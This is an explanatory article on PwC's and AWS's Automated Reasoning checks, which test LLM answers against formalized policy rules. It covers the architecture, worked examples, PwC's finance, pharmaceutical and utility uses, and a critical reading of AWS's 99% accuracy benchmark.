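# PwC and AWS: Automated Reasoning checks for regulated industries

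## What did PwC and AWS announce, and how do the checks work?

Automated Reasoning checks are a feature of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. They test text generated by large language models (LLMs), a type of AI model, against a set of formal rules. LLMs can produce false statements, usually called hallucinations, that read as fluently as true ones. A company that wants an LLM to answer questions about its refund terms, or to draft material that a drug regulator may read, needs a way to catch these errors. The checks translate each answer into logic and determine whether it follows from the company's rules, contradicts them, or does neither.

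In December 2024 PwC, an accounting and consulting network with more than 370,000 people in 149 countries, said it would build the feature into products for its clients. PwC or AWS wrote nearly everything public about the results.

### The agreement of December 2024

PwC and AWS announced a "strategic collaboration agreement" on generative AI on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Automated Reasoning checks were one part of the agreement. In its press release, PwC (2024) described a series of industry-specific applications that the two companies would build on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running LLMs from several developers. PwC named pharmaceuticals, financial services and energy among the highly regulated industries it hoped to serve.

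PwC said it would add the checks to its existing Maestro Medical Legal Review product, to validate that LLM-written content complies with regulations, and to its call-centre products, to help clients confirm that agents follow company protocols. The release gives no deadline, price or accuracy target for either, and the two client executives quoted in it discuss PwC and AWS but don't mention the checks. The trade publication CIO Dive also reported the additions as a plan, something PwC was "set to" do.

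In Amazon's press release of the same day, AWS wrote that PwC "is using" the checks, both internally and in products for clients in financial services, healthcare and life sciences. PwC used "will" in its own announcement, and listed energy but not healthcare. The two accounts could both be accurate if PwC had early access and was already experimenting. PwC's wording is safer to rely on, though, because AWS was offering the feature only as a preview and clients were probably not using it regularly.

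The main dates since then are these:

- 3 December 2024: AWS opened the preview. Customers had to request access, and the feature ran in a single AWS region, Oregon, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024).
- 6 August 2025: AWS made the feature generally available in six regions, three American and three European, as set out in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Matt Wood, PwC's technology and innovation chief, called the firm AWS's "launch collaborator" in the accompanying blog post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025).
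- 13 August 2025: The two companies published a joint post on their work. Likens, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *PwC and AWS Build Responsible AI with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock*, presented three uses and gave the same three industries as their initial focus.
- 16 June 2026: AWS added a seventh region, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

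### From policy document to policy model

The checks are part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's set of filters and checks for an LLM's inputs and outputs. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, an AWS research paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the checks work. It calls the system ARc and divides it into two stages. The first runs ahead of time, once for each set of rules, and the second runs every time there is an answer to check.

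In the first stage, the customer uploads a policy document, which can be any ordinary-language text that contains the rules, such as a staff handbook, a compliance manual or a regulation. The customer also adds a note on what the checks are for, with a sample question and answer. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* uses an airline's rules on changing tickets as an example, with a note that includes an instruction to ignore the document's ID number.

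Because LLMs reason less well over long texts, the software splits the document into short spans. An LLM goes through each span, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes them as variables, types and rules. A variable has a name, a type (true-or-false, whole number, decimal, or one value from a fixed list) and a description in plain words. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page of the product's documentation, gives this rule as an example:

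`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The notation is SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic software, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. The line means that if an employee is full-time and has more than 12 months of service, they are eligible for parental leave.

When the LLM produces a malformed line, the software returns it with the error so the LLM can try again. The software then joins the pieces from all the spans. It merges variables that are close enough in meaning, gives separate names to variables that share a name but differ in meaning, and removes exact duplicates. The result is the policy model, a formal version of the document, which can be large. An and colleagues obtained 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 types from one real 274-page document.

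AWS gives two figures for how much text the service can take. The August 2025 post advertised builds of up to 122,880 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), or roughly 100 pages. The user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives a much lower limit of 50,000 characters per input document and advises customers to split longer documents and merge the results.

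People can then inspect and correct the policy model, though nothing forces them to. They have several aids:

- An automatic check flags unused variables and rules that contradict each other.
- Reviewers who do not read SMT-LIB can read the rules in a stiff kind of English. Fixed templates produce it, so no LLM has a chance to introduce a fresh error at this point.
- A "fidelity report" scores how much of the document the model covers and how accurately, and links each rule to the sentences behind it. AWS announced links of this kind in February 2026, in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

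There are two kinds of test. In the first, the software generates a scenario from the rules, and someone who knows the policy judges whether it could really happen. If it couldn't, the policy model is wrong, because this test doesn't involve translating ordinary language. In the second, the customer writes a question and an answer and states the expected result. If the actual result differs, the error may be in the policy model or in the translation of the test. Since June 2026, the software has been able to do some of the repairs. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one tool that works out which changes would make a policy pass its tests, and another that rewrites unclear variable descriptions.

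Once satisfied, the customer saves a fixed version and attaches it to a guardrail.

### From answer to finding

In the second stage, several LLMs (three in the setup that An and colleagues describe) independently translate a question and an LLM's answer into premises and a conclusion. For example, if a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible, the premises are that `isFullTime` is true and `tenureMonths` is 18. The conclusion is that `eligibleForParentalLeave` is true.

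If the employee writes "2 years" and the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", an LLM may not convert the figure to 24 months, or may leave the variable empty. AWS calls variable descriptions "the single most important factor in translation accuracy".

The software next compares the translations by meaning, so that two differently worded formulas can count as the same. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. Each pair of premises P and conclusion C gets a confidence score. For *k* translations T₁ to Tₖ, and with ⊨ standing for "logically implies", the score is:

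confidence(P, C) = (number of Tᵢ for which Tᵢ ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and Tᵢ ⊭ ¬P) ÷ *k*

The score is the share of translations that imply "if P, then C". The second condition excludes translations that rule out P, because they would imply "if P, then C" whatever C is. Three matching translations give a score of 1. If one of the three has the opposite conclusion, the software keeps both versions, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

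In the paper's version, all three translations must agree by default. If they don't, the result is "translation ambiguous", and the customer receives two competing translations with a scenario in which they differ. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the question "Can they take leave?" as a typical cause, when the text doesn't make clear who "they" are. A customer can lower the agreement threshold so that more answers get a definite result, but more of those results will then rest on a wrong translation.

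Translations that pass go to the SMT solver together with the policy model, M. The solver searches for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows. The solver also searches for a case in which the conclusion is true, to check whether the rules exclude it. The verdict is called a finding.

| Finding | Logical condition | In plain words | What comes with it |
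|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Given the rules and premises, the conclusion must be true | The rules that prove it |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Given the rules and premises, the conclusion must be false | The rules it breaks |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | The conclusion may be true or false, depending on facts not given | One scenario each way |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises conflict with the rules or with each other, or the rules conflict among themselves | The rules in conflict |

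Impossible takes precedence over the other three findings because anything follows from a contradiction. Without this rule, an answer with contradictory premises, such as an employee being both full-time and part-time, would meet the conditions for both Valid and Invalid. Two further findings cover text that the solver does not evaluate. "No translations" means that the policy model has no variables for the text's subject, and "too complex" means that the input exceeds the processing limits. One answer can contain several claims, each with its own finding, and the overall result is the worst of those findings.

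The checks report findings but do not block answers. The customer's own software has to show the answer, withhold it, ask the user for a missing fact, or send the LLM the rules the answer broke and ask for a rewrite. An and colleagues put the average delay at 5 to 15 seconds per check. The checks work only on complete answers, so a chatbot that relies on them cannot display its reply word by word as it writes. They also work only in English.

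### A worked example: park admission

An and colleagues illustrate the process with the admission rules of a park:

- Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount. Any discount brings a flat $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission in credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in blocks of five. Using any of them caps the discount at 25%.
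- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit. The chatbot answers: "No, $35.40 is not enough."

The obvious calculation supports the chatbot. A 40% discount lowers the $37.50 low-season fee to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75, leaving the visitor 35 cents short.

Credits shrink the discount to 25%, but they still save the visitor enough to get in. The discounted fee is $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing charge. Credits that cost $9 cover $15 of that, and the visitor pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total expense is $32.125, or $35.3375 with tax, which leaves the visitor about six cents. No other purchase works, because ten credits save too little and twenty would exceed the 50% limit.

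In the translation, the premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is low season and the funds are $35.40. The conclusion is that the park does not admit the visitor. The solver finds one case in which the conclusion is true (no credits, $35.75) and another in which it is false (three blocks of credits). The premises don't settle which case applies, so the finding is Satisfiable. It is not Valid, because the second case is a counterexample, or Invalid, because a visitor who buys no credits will be turned away.

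"No" is bad advice for someone standing at the gate, and the result "Satisfiable" understates the problem. The two scenarios are more useful because they differ in the use of credits, which points to what the answer left out. An and colleagues gave the same question to two 2025 LLMs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both approved the "No". Both had considered credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount, without doing the calculation.

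### Exact deduction, fallible translation

The solver made no mistake in the park example, and its deduction is as exact as arithmetic. But it works only on formulas, and LLMs wrote all of them, first when they turned the policy document into rules and again when they turned the answer into premises and a conclusion. In its documentation, AWS describes the solver's step as "mathematically sound" and warns that the translation of answers "may contain errors".

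The two translations have different safeguards. Comparing the LLMs' translations of an answer catches a misreading only if the LLMs do not all share it. If three models make the same mistake, the confidence score is still 1. An and colleagues describe no such comparison for the policy document. Automatic checks catch bad syntax and contradictions in the rules, but a rule can pass both checks and still misstate what the document means. Mostly, people have to find such errors by reviewing and testing the policy model, which may not happen.

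AWS's parental-leave example shows how a small slip in translating a policy into logic can change the finding. In the documentation, the policy is "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave", and the finding is Invalid when a chatbot grants leave to someone with three months' service. Most readers would agree, but the sentence literally covers only people who have served a year and leaves everyone else's eligibility open. An LLM that formalizes it literally will write a one-way rule, like the SMT-LIB line quoted earlier, under which an employee is eligible if their service is long enough. That rule doesn't exclude the three-month employee, so the finding for the same wrong answer is Satisfiable. One of the responses AWS suggests for a Satisfiable finding is to show the user the answer with a caveat.

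## What has PwC built for finance, pharmaceuticals and utilities?

In their joint post of August 2025, Likens and colleagues describe three uses of the checks: sorting AI applications into legal risk classes for financial firms, reviewing pharmaceutical marketing, and managing power outages. PwC teams developed all three, according to the post. Each use has a short description, a list of benefits and a workflow diagram, but the text contains no sample rule, test result or error rate. The pharmaceutical case is the only one where they describe PwC adding the checks to a product that already had other controls.

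### Finance: sorting AI applications under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets extensive requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. A bank with many AI tools therefore needs to know how the Act classifies each one.

PwC's solution starts from a written description of an AI application. The rules are the Act's classification criteria, which PwC converts into a policy model. An LLM proposes a risk class, and the checks test whether that class follows from the description and the rules. The user also gets a record of the reasoning and help finding the controls that the class requires. Likens and colleagues present the solution as support for expert judgement, so a compliance specialist presumably makes the final decision. They don't describe what happens when the specialist disagrees with a finding.

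The post also overstates the legal duty when it says that the Act requires organisations to classify and verify all their AI applications. Article 6, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets the classification test. It requires a written assessment only from a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or has it developed) that considers its system not high-risk even though the system falls within a listed use. That provider must also register the system and show the assessment to the authorities on request.

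There are two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that fall under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I and need an outside safety assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which matters more to banks and insurers. A system on the second route escapes the high-risk class if its provider intends it only to do one of these things:

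- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers

The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. Simplified, the whole test fits on one line:

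highRisk ⇔ (productLaw ∧ outsideAssessment) ∨ (annexIII ∧ (profiling ∨ ¬exempt))

An SMT solver would have no difficulty with this formula. The work lies in deciding whether each variable is true for a particular system, and how hard that is varies a lot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include many financial examples, some of which are nearly mechanical:

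| What the system does | High-risk under Annex III? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scores individuals for mortgages | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring of natural persons |
| Scores companies from their balance sheets | No | It doesn't evaluate a natural person |
| Sets interest rates from a credit score produced elsewhere | No | Pricing alone is outside the credit-scoring entry |
| Scores applicants and sets their rates in one process | Yes | The system includes the scoring |
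| Scores applicants for travel loans only | No | The Commission doesn't count these as an essential service |
| Prices life or health insurance for individuals | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Prices car or home insurance | No | Annex III lists only life and health |

Other cases need judgement. Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but the European Commission applies it only where fraud detection is the main intended use. A tool that looks for forged income statements qualifies for the exception. If it also estimates whether the applicant can repay, someone has to decide which use is the main one.

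The exemption for preparatory tasks is harder still. Suppose a bank describes a tool that summarises loan applications for a loan officer. The guidelines exempt a similar tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, because it only summarises and the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. They do not exempt a tool that makes a specific recommendation on a case. A loan summary could fall between the two. For example, a summary that opens with three missed payments makes no recommendation but may well influence the officer. An LLM has to use the bank's description to set `preparatoryTask` to true or false, or leave it unset, and the finding depends on that choice.

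It would also be wrong to write a rule that a system is not high-risk if a person makes the final decision. The Commission counts human involvement only as evidence that one of the four exemptions applies. It also treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a bank that describes only one harmless component could get a class that is correct only for that component.

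Much of consumer lending cannot use the exemptions because it involves profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, including their economic situation. A credit score is almost by definition such an evaluation.

PwC published its solution before the Commission published these guidelines. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the draft didn't appear until May. A policy model built from the Act alone in August 2025 would have had no entry for travel loans, because the Act doesn't mention them. Likens and colleagues don't say who updates the rules when the law or its interpretation changes.

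The law has in fact changed since. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which narrows the definition of a safety component and postpones the high-risk duties. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the published text, gives the new dates:

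- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, including credit scoring and life and health insurance. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for those that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2027.

A system already on the market before its duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that classifies its credit-scoring tools in late 2026 is therefore preparing for duties that are a year away.

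It is unclear how far PwC has taken this use. When AWS made the checks generally available, PwC's Matt Wood named "pharma, utilities, and cloud compliance" as the areas where PwC was working with them. PwC's page of AWS products repeats that list, which omits finance. The joint project listed under financial services in AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* is a forecasting system for the finance team of the carmaker Lucid Motors, and is unrelated to classifying AI under the Act.

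### Pharmaceuticals: a second check on marketing content

Drug companies put promotional material through medical, legal and regulatory review before using it. Reviewers compare its claims with the drug's approved labelling and the cited evidence, and check whether it presents risks fairly alongside benefits. According to the sales listing for PwC's *Regulated Content Orchestrator*, the average review cycle takes nearly a month, and 40% of content needs another review.

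The Orchestrator is PwC's product for speeding this up. It consists of several AI agents, programs that use LLMs to carry out tasks, built around a rules engine that PwC adapts to the company, region, product and medical use. Walton, Mansfield and Jorgenson (2026), in *How pharma companies build agent-enabled commercial models with AWS*, describe how it breaks promotional material into claims, charts, references and images. The agents then perform five kinds of check:

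- how similar the material is to content the company has already approved
- whether the approved labelling and references support each claim
- whether the material covers safety and balances benefits with risks
- whether it follows brand and editorial standards
- whether someone has correctly made the changes that reviewers asked for

PwC added Automated Reasoning checks to these controls. Likens and colleagues call the checks a "secondary validation layer" in generating marketing content, and write that the Orchestrator team worked with AWS on the feature at an early stage. They don't make clear what the checks test. In one place it seems to be the marketing content, and in another it is the Orchestrator's analysis of that content.

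The errors that the checks can catch depend on whether they run on the content itself or on the agents' analysis of it. As an invented example, suppose a company requires any leaflet that states a drug's benefit to also state its most serious risk. Checks run on the leaflet can catch a missing risk statement that the agents overlooked. Checks run on the agents' analysis will miss the error if the analysis wrongly records that the statement is there.

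A check on the leaflet can establish that a risk statement is present, assuming the translation is right, but a reviewer has to judge whether the statement is prominent enough or whether a cheerful photograph undercuts it. The checks work only on text, so charts and images would need a written description first. They also support only English, which is awkward for a product that PwC sells as globally scalable. Likens and colleagues do not mention the restriction to text or the restriction to English.

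Agents handle the routine checks and pass exceptions to human reviewers, according to Walton and colleagues, and PwC reserves "human checkpoints" for items that need medical, legal or regulatory judgement. The client can adjust which items go to which reviewers. None of these accounts makes clear whether a person approves every item before release, or whether a finding of Valid can exempt an item from human review.

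The sales listing says that the Orchestrator is in production at one of the ten largest pharmaceutical companies, which it doesn't name, and that clients can expect review times to fall by up to 90%. Both claims are about the Orchestrator as a whole, and the listing doesn't mention Automated Reasoning checks. Walton and colleagues don't mention them either, although they name about ten AWS services that the product uses, including Amazon Bedrock. There is good reason to think that PwC built the checks into a version of the Orchestrator by August 2025, but there is no public confirmation that the version now in production uses them.

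#### What happened to the 2024 plans

In December 2024, PwC planned to add the checks to Maestro Medical Legal Review, a pharmaceutical product. Eight months later, the joint post described the Orchestrator instead and did not mention Maestro. As of May 2026, PwC's list of its AI products on AWS also included the Orchestrator but not Maestro.

The Orchestrator does much the same job as Maestro, so it may be Maestro under a new name, or its replacement. It could also be a separate product that PwC chose to develop further. PwC does not appear to have explained publicly how the two are related.

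The three uses in the joint post don't include the other plan, which was to use the checks in call-centre products. The product list includes Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, as a technology PwC works with, but doesn't mention using the checks there. There's no public sign that PwC carried out the plan, though it may have done so for a client without announcing it.

### Utilities: classifying outages and sending crews

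The third use is for electricity companies dealing with outages. An AI system classifies an outage by severity and proposes a response, and the checks test the proposal against the utility's procedures. The solution can also help write those procedures from regulatory guidelines. Likens and colleagues give a target time and a type of response for each of three severity levels, which makes this the most concrete of the three uses. As an illustration, their description could become these three rules:

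1. If an outage is normal, then assign it to an available crew, with a target of 3 hours.
2. If an outage is medium, then expedite the dispatch, with a target of 6 hours.
3. If an outage is critical, then start emergency procedures and send customers proactive messages, with a target of 12 hours.

Suppose a dispatcher asks, "There is a medium outage on Elm Street. What should we do?" and the AI system answers, "Expedite the dispatch, with a target of 6 hours." The premise is `severity = medium`, and the conclusion is `dispatch = expedited` and `targetHours = 6`. The conclusion follows from the premise and Rule 2, so the finding is Valid.

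If the system answers, "Assign it to the next available crew, with a target of 3 hours," the finding is Invalid, because rule 2 requires a different dispatch and target for the same premise. According to AWS, the software rewrites or improves the response after an Invalid or Satisfiable finding.

Even if the Elm Street outage has cut power to a hospital and any experienced dispatcher would call it critical, the first answer is still Valid. This is because "medium" was given as a premise, and the three rules specify how to respond to a medium outage but don't define one.

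The solution is also supposed to verify the severity class, so PwC's actual policy model must contain rules that define the levels. The post doesn't give these rules, but one might be "If a hospital has lost power, the outage is critical." With that rule added, and an outage report that mentions the hospital, the classification "medium" would be Invalid. This is an improvement because it catches an LLM that draws the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

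But the check still depends on the report. If the report wrongly states that no hospital has lost power, the rules may well support "medium", and the finding could be Valid. If the report doesn't mention hospitals, the finding is likely to be Satisfiable, because the outage could be medium or critical depending on whether a hospital has lost power. Someone has to find that out, because rewriting the answer won't help much.

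The post calls the solution "decision support", which suggests that a dispatcher makes the final choice, but it doesn't say whether the software can send a crew on its own. It also doesn't name a utility that uses the solution. The checks are probably fast enough, since each takes seconds and the shortest target is three hours.

The targets are odd because the most serious outages have the longest one. Likens and colleagues do not explain why, or say what the hours measure. If they measure the time until power is back, the order makes sense, because a line brought down by a storm takes longer to repair than a blown fuse. If they measure the time until a crew arrives, the order looks backwards. The checks could not settle this, because with rule 3 in the policy model, an answer that gives a critical outage 12 hours is Valid whether the number comes from a considered policy or a typing error.

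Likens and colleagues write that the solution creates procedures based on "NERC and FERC requirements", but do not identify any of those requirements. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales in the United States. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the bulk-power system, meaning the large power stations and high-voltage lines that supply whole regions. The Federal Power Act gives those standards legal force in the US, and its definition of the bulk-power system excludes facilities used in local distribution.

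An outage on Elm Street would normally be a local distribution problem, and state regulators usually oversee how utilities handle those. NERC's standards could matter if a failure on the high-voltage network caused the outage. For ordinary neighbourhood outages, the 3, 6 and 12-hour targets more likely come from a utility's own policy or state rules, or PwC may have chosen them as examples.

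## Does a passed check prove that an answer complies?

A passed check does not by itself prove that an answer complies. A Valid finding proves that a conclusion follows from certain premises and rules, all written as formulas. Whether the answer complies with the law also depends on how well those formulas match the company's rules, the answer and the facts. AWS's own benchmark gives some idea of how often they fail to match.

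### The claim and the case for it

AWS has described the feature in strong terms from the start. In its December 2024 preview notice, AWS promised "verifiable proof" that an LLM's response is accurate. The August 2025 launch post advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", a figure AWS was still using in June 2026. AWS's *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* opens by saying that regulated companies often need "mathematical certainty" that every AI response complies. In April 2026, AWS also promised "audit-ready evidence". PwC's Matt Wood used a vaguer phrase in the launch post, "mathematically assessed safeguards".

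The usual alternative is to ask a second LLM to judge the first one's answer. AWS objects that one probabilistic system cannot give a formal guarantee about another. If an assistant tells a customer that their insurance covers a claim, an LLM judge may agree, but its explanation is also LLM text and could be wrong too. A Valid finding includes the translated premises and conclusion, and the rules that prove the conclusion. An auditor can read those rules, and a separate theorem prover can repeat the deduction. If the answer later turns out to be wrong, someone can look for the faulty formula.

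This is a real advantage, and AWS has sometimes been careful not to overstate it. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) limits the certainty to "defined rules (and under given assumptions)". The same post warns that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions. Peter van der Putten, head of the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, said in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* that the checks could be very useful in narrow domains with known rules but were no "generic silver bullet".

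### What the 99% measures

The best public evidence for the figure is a benchmark that An and colleagues built from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about documents whose answers often hold only under stated conditions. From 391 questions on 59 documents, they made 563 question-and-answer pairs, 377 of them correct. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by deleting a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. Fourteen of the 186 used questions that the document doesn't answer.

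LLMs built the policy models for this test, and nobody corrected them. Because LLM output varies from run to run, An and colleagues checked each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

| | Approved as Valid | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Wrong or incomplete answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The two headline measures follow from these counts:

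soundness = 1 − 10 ÷ 1,689 = 99.4%

recall = 169 ÷ 1,131 = 14.9%

Wrong approvals were rare, but so were approvals of any kind. Out of every 100 correct answers, the checks approved about 15.

Soundness counts only wrong approvals, so a check can score higher by approving fewer answers. A check that approved nothing would have 100% soundness and zero recall. An and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also report recall.

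Soundness also depends on what share of the answers are wrong before the check. In this benchmark a third are wrong, so a check that approved everything would score 67%. With a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time, the same check would score 99%. A company therefore can't apply the 99.4% figure to its own chatbot without knowing how often that chatbot is wrong.

Someone who receives an approved answer will want to know how likely it is to be wrong. In the benchmark, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or 5.6%. With a better chatbot, one that gave wrong answers only 5% of the time, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong if the checks performed as they did here. An and colleagues prefer soundness because their customers handle thousands of requests a day and ask how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval.

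AWS doesn't define "verification accuracy" in the launch post. Soundness is the only measure on which the checks exceed 99% in the benchmark. The first version of the paper appeared three months after the launch post, so AWS may have had other, unpublished tests in mind. But AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in a notice published alongside the launch. Read literally, that describes recall, which was 14.9% in the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

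### How LLM judges did on the same test

An and colleagues also ran LLM judges and several published methods on the benchmark. These are some of the results, with the last column worked out from their counts:

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Soundness | Recall | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
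| Checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| LLM judge, three models must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

The three-model judge made three times as many wrong approvals as the checks, but it also approved more than twice as many correct answers. The gap per approval is modest, with 7.6% of the judge's approvals wrong, compared with 5.6% of the checks'. The counts are also small. Each pair ran three times, so the checks' 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four pairs.

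With only one translation, the checks did about as well as the three-model judge, so the solver alone doesn't explain their lead. The extra soundness came from requiring three translations to agree, which also removed nearly half of the correct approvals. Requiring three judges to agree made much less difference. The panel of three made 30 wrong approvals, compared with 35 for a single judge without extended reasoning.

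LINC, an older academic system that also pairs an LLM with a logic program, rarely approved an answer. It made only one wrong approval, for a soundness of 99.9%, but it approved only 75 correct answers and reached no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

*Know Your Limits*, a paper by university researchers (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar trade-off on real contracts. It compared two ways of checking whether a statement follows from clauses in a non-disclosure agreement: asking an LLM directly, and having the LLM write formulas for an SMT solver. For all five LLMs tested, the solver method accepted fewer unsupported statements. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these errors fell from 20.3% of examples to 3.9%. The solver method also missed more statements that did follow, and overall accuracy rose for Claude but fell for the other four LLMs. This supports AWS's view that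 a solver makes a more cautious checker, though the effect on overall accuracy depends heavily on which LLM writes the formulas.

### What happens to the answers that fail

AWS responds to the low recall by arguing that withholding approval is not a failure, because an LLM can revise the answer or a person can review it. A wrong approval does more damage, because a chatbot that wrongly tells customers they qualify for 0% interest may do so thousands of times. The argument is reasonable for high-stakes uses if revision works or people have time to review the remaining answers. At the benchmark's recall, 85 of every 100 correct answers would need revision or review.

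#### Revision

To test revision, An and colleagues collected customer-facing policies from six businesses and had people vet the policy models. An LLM then rewrote each answer that wasn't Valid. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

The checks themselves supplied those verdicts, so the 46% is the share of answers that passed, some of which may have been wrong. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the two scenarios help the LLM find the missing condition. About 69% of these became Valid within five rounds, compared with a quarter of answers with ambiguous translations and none of those marked Impossible. For ambiguous or missing translations, An and colleagues found that fixing the policy model was more effective than continuing to rewrite the answer.

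Progress was slower on the ConditionalQA questions, where ten rounds raised the Valid share from 10.5% to 23.6%. Human annotators had marked 14 of these questions as unanswerable, which provides some outside evidence. The checks eventually approved a revised answer to one of them, while the three-model LLM judge approved nine in its own revision test. This is a good result for the checks, but the sample is very small. Measured against the LLM judge's verdicts, the soundness of the checks' final approvals was a less favourable 89.9%. However, the judge is itself unreliable and rejects most correct answers, so the true figure could be much higher.

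#### Vetting

Human vetting raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25% to 45.5% in An and colleagues' test of Ryanair's refund policy. The test had 62 items, of which 44 were correct and 18 were not. With the unvetted policy model, the check approved 11 correct items and two incorrect ones. After several person-hours of revision, it approved 20 correct items and no incorrect ones.

One error the reviewers fixed shows why vetting matters. The airline's document begins with a rule denying refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, including one for passengers denied boarding. The LLM had translated the opening rule without its exceptions, so the check returned Impossible for a correct answer about denied boarding. The finding included the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewers what to repair.

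The 100% figure should be read with some caution. The test had only 18 wrong answers, so approving none of them is still compatible with a true rate of wrong approvals of up to about 15%. An and colleagues also kept only about a third of the test items out of the vetting process. Even the vetted model failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

#### Limits of the evidence

An and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their altered answers may not resemble the mistakes that LLMs make in practice. The altered dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't rerun the benchmark exactly. Numerical tables, cross-references and implicit assumptions, which are all common in regulations, can be hard to formalize without human help. Vetting a long document also takes significant upfront effort. All but one of the researchers list an AWS affiliation, and no independent team appears to have repeated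 the benchmark.

### From a Valid finding to legal compliance

For a Valid finding to mean that an answer complies with the law, four things must be true:

1. The policy document states the law correctly.
2. The policy model states the document correctly.
3. The LLMs translate the answer correctly.
4. The facts supplied are true.

The benchmark by An and colleagues tests only the two translations. Its annotators treated each document as the authority and took the facts in each question as given.

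#### The document and the law

The checks compare an answer with the policy document but don't test the document itself. If a company procedure misreads a regulation, an answer that repeats the misreading is Valid. Uploading the regulation itself avoids this error, but official guidance can still add distinctions that the text lacks, as the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act do. When the law changes, answers based on the old law stay Valid until someone updates the policy model. In its 2024 notice, AWS promised to verify compliance with "expert-created" policies, which is narrower than verifying compliance with the law.

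#### The policy model and the document

*Law And Order* (2026), a paper on turning tax law into programs, warns that code can run without errors and still encode a different rule from the statute. AWS researchers Acar and Goldweber write in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), "No proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence."

Testing the policy model helps, but a wrong rule can pass many tests. Suppose a policy grants parental leave after at least 12 months' service, and the LLM writes "more than 12". A test with three or 18 months' service gives the same finding under both rules, so only a test with exactly 12 months exposes the error. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several AWS co-authors, calls this "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness", meaning that the formula gives the expected verdict but doesn't mean the same thing as a reference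 formula.

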